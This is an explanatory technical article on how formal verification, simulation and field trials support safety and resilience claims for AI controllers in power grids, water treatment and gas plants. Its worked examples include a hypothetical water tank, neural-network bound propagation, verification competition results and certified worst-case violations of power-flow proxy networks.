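# Formal verification, simulation and field testing as evidence for resilience claims about AI in critical infrastructure

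## What a resilience claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport and nuclear plants. The organisations that run these systems have used automatic control for decades, mostly fixed rules that an engineer can read and check. Some now also use artificial intelligence programs, which learned their behaviour from data or by trial and error and which nobody can check line by line. An operator who lets such a program help run a power grid or a waterworks has to show that the system stays safe and that service comes back after something goes wrong.

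Engineers offer three kinds of evidence. Formal verification proves, by mathematics or exhaustive computer search, that a model of the system satisfies a precisely stated property. Simulation runs a computer model through many situations and records the outcomes. A field trial runs the real system in its real setting to gather evidence. These support different statements, so it matters exactly what the operator is claiming.

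### What AI does in infrastructure now

The mildest use of AI in critical infrastructure is to advise staff. In 2025 California ISO, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, began a pilot in which large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, help staff manage requests to take equipment out of service for planned maintenance, according to its *2025 year in review*. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that the software supplier wrote synthetic test cases and that grid operators then tested the pilot's four AI agents one at a time, so that they could check accuracy before the whole system was finished.

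Forecasting goes a step further, because operators act on the forecasts. Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) has built a solar forecasting tool called Quartz Solar into its control room. The tool combines satellite images with weather data, refreshes every minute and looks up to 36 hours ahead, and staff use it to decide how much generating capacity to hold in reserve, according to NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*. A bad forecast can therefore leave the grid short of reserve, even though the tool controls no equipment itself. The tool's developer, the non-profit Open Climate Fix, says that it saves £30 million a year and has halved forecasting errors; pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) includes both of these developer-supplied figures.

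Other systems choose set-points, the target values that equipment follows, or operate the equipment directly. K-water, South Korea's public water company, uses AI to do some of each. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, describes AI models that cover all eight treatment processes and recompute every one to five minutes. They set chlorine and coagulant doses, mixer speeds and inlet valve openings. The valve settings depend partly on a predicted water level in the treated-water tank. A separate module forecasts demand and chooses which pumps to run. Shin counts 43 plants nationwide. Visitors from the American Water Works Association toured one of them, at Hwaseong, and AWWA (2025) likewise describes AI controlling valves, dosing, filtration and energy use there.

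The clearest case of direct control is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where the automation company Yokogawa (2025) installed several agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward. The agents run the unit that removes acid gases from raw natural gas. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant, evaluated them, and then connected them to the existing control system in a way that kept the plant's own safety functions available. It reports that the plant uses 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity, but a detailed evaluation is still under way.

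These are mostly savings, which vendors and operators like to publish. Neither Shin nor Yokogawa gives a figure for how far service falls when something breaks or how long it takes to recover. Buyers have noticed how little evidence there is. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven and unauditable outputs hold back wider use at electric utilities. According to OE Digital, DNV gives similar reasons for why grid AI stays in pilot projects, though DNV sells assurance and so has a commercial interest in that explanation.

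### Safety, reliability and resilience

People use the words "safety", "reliability" and "resilience" loosely, which leads to a good deal of bad evidence. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm to people, equipment or the environment. Reliability is how consistently a system does its job over a stated period under stated conditions. Resilience concerns how far service drops after a disturbance and how quickly it returns.

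*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) points out that the international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010:2023, lists safety and reliability as separate characteristics. The report, which grew out of a workshop of verification and robotics researchers, adds robustness, meaning that a system keeps functioning, perhaps at a lower level, when a part fails or an input is wrong. Resilience requires both robustness and a return to normal operation afterward.

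A signalling system that stops every train at the first odd reading is safe but not reliable. A pump that runs for ten years without a fault and then needs three weeks of repair is reliable but not resilient. In practice, these terms get mixed up. In a project report on the solar forecast, NESO writes that resilience increased significantly over the project, and gives as the result an availability above 99.5%. Availability is the share of time during which a service works, so it measures reliability. An availability of 99.5% allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. That could be one 44-hour outage in the middle of a storm or more than 500 outages of five minutes each, and only in the second case could the service be said to recover quickly.

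### The service curve

Earthquake engineers worked out a way to put numbers on this. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed in 2003 that one should plot the quality of an infrastructure service against time. Call that curve Q(t), measured as a percentage of full service, and let Q₀ be its level before the disturbance. The disturbance strikes at time t₀, the curve drops, and it climbs back to Q₀ at time t₁. The loss is the area between the old level and the curve:

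L = ∫ (Q₀ − Q(t)) dt, taken from t₀ to t₁.

If service falls instantly from 100% to 40% and then recovers at a constant rate over six hours, the loss is half of 60 times 6, or 180 percent-hours. A deeper drop or a slower recovery increases the loss.

According to *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, the European project AI4REALNET tests AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control by using software agents to imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures in simulated networks. The project then measures resilience with recovery metrics.

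A single number for the loss is still not enough for a resilience claim, because very different failures can produce the same number. A total blackout of 36 minutes and a 10% shortfall lasting six hours both lose 60 percent-hours of service. The shortfall would hardly affect a hospital, but the blackout could kill someone. A resilience claim therefore has to state a minimum level of service and, separately, the level to which service must return and how quickly.

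A resilience claim also has to name the disturbances it covers, because no system recovers from everything and an AI system may handle one kind of disturbance well and another badly. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that an AI could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or other emergency that its training data represented poorly. Nobody can test every disturbance. Hendrik Hamann, chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, is quoted in POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* as saying that the US grid has billions of plausible futures, and that operators today analyse a few of them.

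Some disturbances will be worse than anyone planned for, so a resilience claim should also give a success rate and state whether it is per disturbance or per year. In a town with two power cuts a year, a success rate of 99% per power cut means one failure every fifty years on average, while 99% per year means one every hundred years.

Finally, the claim needs an operating domain, the range of conditions in which it has to hold, including weather, demand, the state of the equipment and the behaviour of neighbouring operators. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid with several operators and gave AI to more and more of them. The whole grid began to perform worse because the operators without AI could not make sense of the unexpected moves of those with it. Evidence about one AI operator among conventional ones would not have applied to a grid full of AI operators.

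### An invented example: the tank

This invented example is simple enough to work out by hand. A town draws its water from a tank 10 m deep with a floor area of 500 m². Electric pumps fill the tank at up to 600 m³ an hour, and the town uses between 100 and 400 m³ an hour. Every five minutes, a small neural network (a learned function with many adjustable numbers) takes the water level, recent demand and electricity price as inputs and sets the pump rate. Control engineers call the physical process under control the plant, which here is the tank with its pumps and pipes. A one-line model of the plant gives the hourly change in water level, in metres, as the inflow minus the demand, divided by the tank's floor area.

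The water company makes two claims about the controller.

Claim S, the safety claim, is that the level never leaves the range from 1 m to 9 m. Above 9 m the tank may overflow. Below 1 m the outlet may suck in air, and the town's pipes may lose pressure.

Claim R (for resilience) is that in at least 99% of mains power failures, the level stays above 1 m and returns to 5 m within six hours of the failure.

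Each claim has its own operating domain. S applies while the mains power is on, demand is between 100 and 400 m³ an hour and the level sensor works. It could not cover power cuts of unlimited length, because a long enough cut empties any tank. R applies once the power fails. Its disturbance is loss of mains power, its floor is 1 m, its recovery target is 5 m within six hours, and its probability is 99% per event. Using the water level as Q(t) is a simplification, because customers care about what comes out of the tap.

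If the power fails when the tank is at 5 m and the town is drawing its maximum of 400 m³ an hour, the level falls by 0.8 m an hour. After a two-hour cut it stands at 3.4 m. The pumps at full rate then raise it by 0.4 m an hour against the demand, so the tank is back at 5 m after four more hours, just in time. If the same cut begins with the tank at 3 m, the level falls to 1.4 m, which is above the floor, but the climb to 5 m takes nine hours and R fails. A three-hour cut from 3 m would also take the level below the floor, to 0.6 m.

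The controller can do nothing during the cut. It affects R only through how full it kept the tank beforehand and how hard it runs the pumps afterwards. Training that rewards a low electricity bill will favour a low tank just before the cheap night hours. A controller can therefore perform very well in every ordinary week while reducing the reserve that recovery depends on, and evidence from undisturbed operation would not reveal this.

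### What each kind of evidence ranges over

The three kinds of evidence differ first of all in the set of cases that they cover.

| | Proof | Simulation | Field trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges over | every case of a model | sampled cases of a richer model | sampled cases of the real system |
| Claim S ("never") | can establish it for the model | can refute it for the simulator, cannot establish it | can refute it for the real tank, cannot establish it |
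| Claim R, floor and recovery time | can establish both for every power cut up to a stated length | can estimate how often both hold | can show both in the few cuts that occur |
| Claim R, the 99% | only if someone supplies the odds of long cuts and low tanks | can estimate it, given realistic inputs | too few events |

S suits proof because "never" covers infinitely many combinations of level and demand, which sampling cannot exhaust. In the one-line model, the level can rise by at most about 8 cm in five minutes and fall by at most 7 cm. If a proof shows that the network always stops the pumps above 8.9 m and always runs them at full rate below 1.1 m, then S follows for the model, provided the level starts inside the range. Farrell and colleagues describe this general pattern as assumption and guarantee, in which the system guarantees some properties if others hold. Here the assumption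 is that conditions stay within the operating domain, so the proof does not cover a day when the town draws 450 m³ an hour.

For R, a proof can show that, in the model, the tank is back at 5 m within six hours if a cut lasts two hours or less, the tank is at 5 m or higher when it starts, and the pumps then run at full rate. The proof does not establish what share of real cuts last two hours or less, or how often the tank holds at least 5 m when they start, because these depend on the local grid and how the controller usually operates. Methods such as probabilistic model checking compute exact probabilities within a model, but someone must supply the input probabilities.

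Simulation is well suited to testing the 99% figure. Nobody has to reason about all of a simulator's states at once, so it can include details such as pumps that restart slowly, demand that peaks at breakfast and a valve that sticks. It may be a digital twin, a simulation of one particular real system that staff keep up to date with data from that system. The company could draw 10,000 power cuts from its records, with their lengths and times of day, simulate each one and count the runs that meet the floor and the deadline. If 9,940 do, the estimate is 99.4%, with a small sampling error. The larger error comes from the simulator and the list of cuts, because the estimate describes only those. If the records contain no winter storm, the estimate does not cover one.

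A trial doesn't depend on whether the model is right, but it yields few events. With two power cuts a year, a year-long trial yields two, far too few to tell 99% from 90%. The company can stage cuts by opening a breaker, but it will do so on a quiet day with a crew standing by, so those cuts won't be typical. A cautious operator may begin in shadow mode, where staff record the AI's decisions without carrying them out. NESO's *Volta Programme* roadmap includes such a stage for its AI dispatch tools. For the tank, shadow mode would show which pump rates the network outputs, but the old controller would still control the level, so the trial would not test S or R directly.

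Field trials are more useful for testing the assumptions behind proofs and simulations. They can show whether the pumps deliver 600 m³ an hour and whether demand stays below 400. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for grasping space debris that was tested both in simulation and on a physical testbed. Its developers found that some requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. If the real tank drops to 0.9 m even once while the power is on, demand is in range and the sensor is working, S is false for that tank. The proof may still contain no error, in which case the pumps, the pipes or the software differ from the model.

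## Proving properties of a neural network

To prove a property of a neural network, an engineer first chooses a set X of inputs to cover and a set F of outputs that count as safe. The property is that for every input x in X, the network's output f(x) lies in F. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof and returns "proved", "disproved" or "unknown". It is sound if it returns "proved" only when the property is true of the model it checked.

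The safety claim for the water tank relied on the network always stopping the pumps above 8.9 m. For that property, X contains every combination of a level between 8.9 and 9 m, a recent demand between 100 and 400 m³ an hour, and an electricity price within a range that the water company has to choose. F contains every pump command of zero or less, if the pumps treat negative commands as "off". A similar property covers levels from 1 to 1.1 m, where the command has to be the full 600 m³ an hour. The proof will not cover prices outside the chosen range or unusually high demand.

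Testing can't prove such a property. Trying every combination of a thousand values for each of the three inputs would take a billion tests, and the network could still violate the property at values between those tested.

### Bounding the output

Most networks that engineers try to verify combine weighted sums with a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For example, ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Each unit that applies ReLU to a weighted sum is called a neuron.

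Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier needs a method that also works on networks with thousands of neurons.

The simplest method pushes ranges through the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1. The sum then lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but useless here, because 2 is more than 1.5 and the verifier has to return "unknown". The bound is too loose because the method treats the two neurons as independent. It allows both to output 1 at once, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

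Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. When x is between 0 and 1, −x is never positive, so the neuron ReLU(−x) outputs 0 and y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) outputs 0 and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover all of X, so the property holds.

Splits multiply quickly in a large network, so modern verifiers first try to keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, describe the most widely used family of methods, which goes by the name CROWN. It encloses every neuron between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, the line (z + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(z). If we add up the lines for both neurons, we get

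y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x terms cancel and the proof succeeds without a split. Computer scientists call this method bound propagation because the verifier carries the bounds from layer to layer until they reach the output.

The lower line can be any line αz with α between 0 and 1, since all of these stay on or below ReLU(z). Suppose we want to show that y is never negative. With a slope of 1 for ReLU(x) and 0 for ReLU(−x), we can prove only that y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. With equal slopes, we get y ≥ 0. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically until the bound stops improving.

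Even the best straight-line bound can be higher than a function's true maximum. Over the same range of x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, but its best straight-line upper bound is 0.75. Splitting the range at x = 0 and bounding each part separately lowers the bound to 0.5.

### Exact answers and what they cost

An older approach turns the network into an optimisation problem and has a solver find the worst output directly. Consider a neuron whose input z can have either sign, with lowest value l and highest value u. The engineer adds a switch b, which is either 0 or 1, and puts four constraints on the neuron's output ẑ:

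ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z, ẑ ≤ u·b, ẑ ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

These constraints force ẑ to equal z when b is 1 and to equal 0 when b is 0. This matches ReLU exactly, so the solver returns the true worst case rather than an estimate. This is called a mixed-integer encoding because the problem combines integer variables, such as b, with continuous ones.

Exact verification gets harder as networks grow because every switch doubles the number of possible settings. The two-neuron example has four settings, while a network with 50 undecided neurons has about 10¹⁵. Solvers can rule out most settings without trying them, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Giraud and colleagues add that nonlinear physics, such as the equations for power flow, often makes the exact problem intractable.

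The leading tools now combine quickly computed bounds with splitting, in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first computes straight-line bounds for the whole of X. If these don't prove the property, it picks a neuron and treats positive and negative inputs to that neuron as separate cases. It computes new bounds for each case, drops the cases it has proved and splits the rest again. The search ends when no cases remain or when the verifier finds a counterexample, an actual input that breaks the property. β-CROWN works this way on ReLU networks, and an extension, GenBaB, can also split functions such as squares, which appear in power-flow equations.

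With unlimited time, branch and bound always ends in "proved" or "disproved". In practice, engineers set a time limit, and a search that reaches it ends in "unknown". This result may only mean that the bounds were loose, so it is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

A search can also bound the worst case from both sides. Relaxed bounds limit how bad the output can be, and the worst case is at least as bad as the output for any allowed input. *E-Globe* (2026) describes a verifier that tightens both bounds, which gives the engineer a certified safety margin as well as a yes-or-no answer. The margin is more useful to an operator, because a controller that stays just inside a limit leaves little room for error in the model.

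All these methods treat the network as a mathematical function. Because of rounding errors or bugs in the verifier, a property proved for that function may not hold for the program that runs on site.

### How far the tools have come

Much of the early work used 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft, passes them through 300 neurons in six layers and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the one with the lowest score. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues defined ten properties and checked them with their verifier, Reluplex. A single check took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

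The best tools now handle these same properties easily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, each within the limit of 116 seconds. "Solved" means that the tool correctly determined whether the property holds, which it does in 139 of the instances. The network violates the property in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

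The 2026 ranking lists thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, came first with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. Vibecheck, which two developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,279. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, scored 1,814, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, scored 1,726. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT was second and PyRAT third (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

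The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Of the 209 it did not solve, 207 concern networks that process or generate images. Its results on six of the benchmarks were as follows.

| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
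| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ml4acopf (power flow) | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ViT (images, transformer design) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs (images) | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network easily, partly because some of that network's properties let only a single pixel change. But it failed on 77 of 200 cases involving vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. However, the benchmark's proposers had removed most of the instances with counterexamples, and they warn that it may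 not expose an unsound verifier.

Some networks remain hard to verify even though researchers trained them with certification in mind. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, and it ran out of time on 2,994. He then picked 60 questions for the competition, weighted towards the hard ones, and the best tool solved 38.

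The tank's network, with three inputs and a few dozen neurons, is smaller than an ACAS Xu network, so current tools should prove or disprove its two properties quickly. Networks for a power grid can be harder to verify because they may have hundreds of inputs and the grid's safety limits depend on nonlinear physics.

### Neural networks in place of power-flow calculations

Grid operators repeatedly decide how much each power station should generate. Alternating-current optimal power flow calculates the cheapest plan that meets demand and keeps every generator, voltage and line within its limits. The calculation is slow on a large grid, so researchers train neural networks to imitate its solutions. This is a natural case for verification, because a neural network that is usually right but occasionally produces a plan that overloads a line is of little use to an operator.

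The power-flow benchmark in the competition shows that the tools can handle such networks, but it tests a fairly narrow property. Each instance starts from one pattern of demand for which a workable plan exists and lets the demand vary around it. The verifier must show that the network's plan breaks the limits by no more than some tolerance. The researchers from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory who built the benchmark chose the variation and the tolerance so that a simple automated attack would not find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN's 62 proofs therefore cover only demand near individual patterns, while an operator wants to know about the whole range of demand that the grid will have to meet.

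Giraud and colleagues used four standard test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. Every load could vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. For each grid, they generated 55,000 demand patterns and solved each one with the conventional calculation. They used 40,000 patterns for training, 10,000 for tuning and 5,000 for testing.

Giraud and colleagues compared two designs. A "power network" predicts the output and voltage of each generator, and a conventional solver then works out the state of the rest of the grid. This is 40 to 140 times faster than the full calculation. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, and all the other quantities follow by algebra. This is 6,780 to 60,397 times faster. They could certify every limit with the voltage network but only the generator settings with the power network, because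 its solver works by repeated approximation, which bound propagation can't handle.

Giraud and colleagues trained two versions of each design, one of them in the ordinary way. For the other, they computed CROWN bounds during training and penalised the network for the worst violation the bounds allowed anywhere in the load range. Ordinary penalties apply only to the demand patterns in the training set, so the network can still produce violations for patterns that fall between them.

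They then used α,β-CROWN to look for the worst case. Since the tool can only prove or disprove a given property, they ran it inside a binary search. At each step, they had it try to prove that no violation exceeds a chosen value. If the proof succeeded, they tried a lower value. If the tool found a counterexample or ran out of time, they tried a higher one. They limited the whole search to 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones. The result is the lowest value for which a proof succeeded, so it is a valid upper bound on the violation even when a timeout makes it looser.

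### Sampled and certified worst cases

One table in the study compares the worst violation among the 5,000 test patterns with the certified worst case for the full load range. The figures below show how far any generator's real power output goes beyond its limits, in "per unit", the relative scale that power engineers use. On these test grids, one unit of power is normally 100 MW.

| Grid and design | Ordinary training: worst sample | Ordinary training: certified | Training with bounds: worst sample | Training with bounds: certified |
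|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, power network | 0.00 | 2.37 | 0.00 | 1.31 |
| 118 buses, power network | 0.00 | 6.06 | 0.00 | 1.14 |
| 300 buses, power network | 0.00 | 29.73 | 0.00 | 16.50 |
| 793 buses, power network | 0.00 | 38.86 | 0.00 | 4.11 |
| 57 buses, voltage network | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses, voltage network | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses, voltage network | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
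| 793 buses, voltage network | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

In the tests, none of the power networks exceeded a generator's real power limits. But after ordinary training, the certificate for the largest grid rules out only violations above 38.86 units, or nearly 3,900 MW. Five thousand tests without a violation are good evidence that violations are rare for demand patterns like those in the test set, but they don't show how large a violation could be.

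The certified column, however, gives only an upper limit on each violation. The true worst case lies between the sampled figure and the certified one. For the 118-bus voltage network trained with bounds, that range is 1.48 to 2.32, which is fairly precise. For the 793-bus voltage network with ordinary training, it is 0.75 to 3,820. The upper figure corresponds to 382,000 MW, about 29 times the total demand on that grid, and is almost useless to an operator. Giraud and colleagues attribute such figures to loose bounds and short time limits.

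A further experiment supports this explanation. Giraud and colleagues narrowed the load range step by step and certified the networks again. For the power networks, nearly all the worst-case violations shrank to at most 5% of their original size. For the voltage networks, large violations remained even when the loads could barely change. If the loads can hardly vary, neither can the network's output, so most of the remaining violation must come from the verification method rather than the network. Voltage networks are harder to verify because the verifier has to follow their output through several nonlinear formulas to get a generator's power.

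Part of the gap also comes from the choice of X. In the test patterns, loads tend to rise and fall together, as they do in reality, with a correlation of 0.75. The certificate instead covers loads that vary independently between 60% and 100%. The 793-bus grid has 503 loads, so X includes a vast number of combinations that no real day would produce, such as every second town at its peak while its neighbours are at their minimum. Covering these combinations makes the certificate stronger than the operator needs and the network's figure worse. A set X that accounted for the correlation would be more realistic, but the operator would then have to justify the correlation as an assumption.

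### What "verified" means here

Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all operational constraints of the voltage networks, by which they mean that they have a guaranteed ceiling on the violation for each kind of limit. Most of those ceilings are above zero, so they don't prove that the networks never break a limit. After training with bounds, however, the ceiling is 0.00 for line flows on the 57-bus grid and for generator voltages in the 118-bus power network. These two results prove, to two decimal places, that the limits hold.

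Elsewhere the improvement is large but not sufficient. On the 793-bus grid, training with bounds cut the certified worst violation of a bus's voltage limit from 53 times the nominal voltage to 35% of it, whereas grids normally stay within 5% or 10% of nominal. Giraud and colleagues accept that this figure may have to come down before wide use. They are less worried about the generators, because an operator can clamp a generator's setting to its permitted range but can't set the resulting voltages and line flows directly.

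Clamping a network's predictions to the permitted ranges helps, but a plan also has to balance supply and demand. Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, clamped the predictions of a network for the 118-bus grid. This removed every limit violation in their tests and raised the cost error only from 0.05% to 0.07%, but it left an average power-balance error of 0.04 units. On a real grid, something else would have to make up that difference.

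Balance is a weak point of the voltage network too, because the demand its predicted voltages imply at each bus doesn't quite match the real demand. On the 793-bus grid, training with bounds improved the certificate but lowered the match for real power at individual buses to 84.9%, from 89.5% with ordinary training. The certificate covers only the voltages that the network predicts. If the actual demand differs from what those voltages imply, the grid will settle in a different state, which the certificate does not cover. The power network avoids this problem because its solver enforces the balance, but then nobody can certify the line flows, which exceeded their limits in the 300-bus tests. Neither design yet offers both a physically consistent plan and a proof about every limit.

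Smaller networks might make tighter certificates practical to compute. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a very small network, added ten neurons to each of its two hidden layers, and repeated this until the error stopped falling. For the 118-bus grid, the final network had 50 neurons per layer, compared with 472 in their comparison networks. They argue that verifiers such as α,β-CROWN could then certify the network fast enough for real-time use. This is plausible, since there are far fewer neurons to split, but they didn't run a verifier. Giraud and colleagues used only 75 to 100 neurons per layer on the same grid and still got ceilings well above the sampled figures. A smaller network also isn't necessarily safer. In tests, the 50-neuron network violated limits by up to 0.18 units before clipping, while one of the wider networks, trained on a different measure of error, stayed below 0.01.

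The more serious restriction for a resilience claim is that Giraud and colleagues certify each network for only one grid layout, with a fixed set of lines whose properties enter the calculation as constants. If a storm takes out a line, the constants change and the certificate no longer applies, just when the operator most needs it. To cover the loss of any single line, someone would have to certify the network again for each altered grid and probably retrain it. Training the largest voltage network took 28 hours. The load range also stops at 100% of nominal, so a heatwave that pushes demand above that level falls outside X.

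Each certificate also covers only one plan for one moment. Power stations can only change their output so fast, and Giraud and colleagues leave limits of this kind to future work. Two consecutive plans could therefore each respect every certified limit and still require a power station to change its output faster than it can.

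## Proving that controller and plant stay safe together

A proof about a network's outputs does not establish how the plant will respond to them. Suppose a verifier has proved that the tank's network always stops the pumps when the level is above 8.9 m. In the town's tank, which has a floor area of 500 m², this keeps the level below 9 m. If the same network controls a tank with half the floor area, the level can rise by 17 cm in the five minutes between decisions. It can therefore go from 8.9 m to 9.07 m before the next command, which makes claim S false even though the proved property of the network still holds.

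To prove S, an engineer has to reason about the whole loop, in which the controller reads the state of the plant, sends a command and then reads the new state. Let x be the state, u the command and x′ = g(x, u) the model of how fast the state changes. For the tank, x is the level, u is the pump rate and d is the demand, so the model in metres per hour is

x′ = (u − d) / 500.

### Reachable sets

The most direct method is to compute every state the plant can reach. The engineer starts with a set R₀ of possible states and computes R₁, the states the plant can reach from R₀ in one control step under any disturbance in the operating domain. R₂ follows from R₁ in the same way, and so on. The system is safe as long as none of these sets contains an unsafe state. With a learned controller, each step requires bounds on the network's commands, which bound propagation can supply, and on the plant's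 response to them.

This suits the resilience claim R because R has a deadline. The earlier hand calculation followed a single case, a two-hour power cut starting at 5 m with maximum demand, whereas a reachable set covers many cases. If the tank holds between 5 and 6 m when the power fails, the level two hours later is between 3.4 and 5.6 m. If the pumps then run at full rate, even the lowest reachable level is back at 5 m by the deadline, for every pattern of demand between 100 and 400 m³ an hour.

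The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with every step. If the calculation doesn't preserve the relationship between pump rate and water level, it has to include the possibility that the pumps run at full rate even when the tank is nearly full. From a starting level of 5 m, the upper end of the computed range would then pass 9 m after four hours, although the real controller would have stopped the pumps. The result also applies only to the period covered, so a 24-hour calculation doesn't prove that the system stays safe after that.

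### Invariants

An invariant is a set of states that the plant cannot leave once it is inside. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives three things to prove: the system starts inside the set, every control step that starts in the set ends in it, and every state in the set is safe. Safety then follows by induction for any number of steps.

For the tank's upper limit, the set is every level up to 9 m. The level rises by at most 1 m an hour, or about 0.08 m per five-minute step, which we can round up to 0.10 m for safety. A guard lets the pumps run only if the level is at or below 8.90 m. There are two cases:

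- If the level is at or below 8.90 m, it rises by at most 0.10 m and ends the step at or below 9.00 m.
- If the level is between 8.90 and 9.00 m, the pumps are off. The town always draws at least 100 m³ an hour, so the level falls.

A tank that starts at or below 9 m therefore never rises above 9 m. The same argument works for the lower limit of 1 m, with a rule that runs the pumps at full rate below 1.10 m.

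Mitsch and Platzer's own example is a water tank with a more flexible guard. Their controller may choose any net inflow up to (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level, x is the current level and ε is the longest time between two decisions. They prove that this limit prevents an overflow however the controller picks a flow within it, so the proof also covers a neural network, as long as something enforces the limit.

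### Barrier certificates

Finding an invariant is harder when a plant has many variables that affect one another. A barrier certificate describes the set with a function h(x) that is zero or positive at every safe state and negative at every unsafe one. In the version that Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use, the function must also satisfy

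∇h(x) · g(x, u) + σ(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes as the plant moves. The function σ increases with h and is zero when h is zero. This means h may fall quickly while the plant is far from danger, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the barrier, so h can never become negative.

With h(x) = 9 − x and σ(h) = 10h, the condition for the tank becomes x′ ≤ 10(9 − x), which doesn't require computing the reachable sets. It allows the level to rise at 1 m an hour up to 8.9 m, at half that speed at 8.95 m and not at all at 9 m.

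In the same way, a barrier with h(x) = x − 1 can show that service never falls below the minimum in a resilience claim. It can't show that service recovers, because a tank could stay at 1.5 m forever without crossing the barrier.

### Lyapunov functions

To prove recovery, engineers use a Lyapunov function V(x), which measures how far the plant is from its set point. V is zero at the set point and positive elsewhere, and it has to fall as the plant moves:

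V′ = ∇V(x) · g(x, u) < 0.

If this holds everywhere in a region where V is below some level c, the plant recovers from any disturbance that leaves it inside that region, which is called the region of attraction. An operator can use the region's size to judge how severe a disturbance the system can recover from.

The basic condition doesn't limit how long the system takes to get close to the set point, because V could fall ever more slowly. A stronger condition, V′ ≤ −aV for some positive a, guarantees that V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−at). Even then V may approach zero without reaching it, so the claim should allow a small tolerance around the set point.

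The tank allows a simpler argument. For levels below 5 m, let V = 5 − x. With the pumps at full rate and demand at most 400 m³ an hour, V falls by at least 0.4 m an hour, so recovery takes at most V/0.4 hours. This bound applies only once the power returns, so the proof also needs a limit on how long the power cut lasts.

### When the plant departs from the model

The tank proof assumes that the level rises by no more than 0.10 m between decisions. If the control computer hangs at 8.90 m with the pumps running, and the next decision comes after 8.4 minutes instead of five, the level can rise by 0.14 m to 9.04 m. The proof contains no mistake, but this assumption does not hold during the delay.

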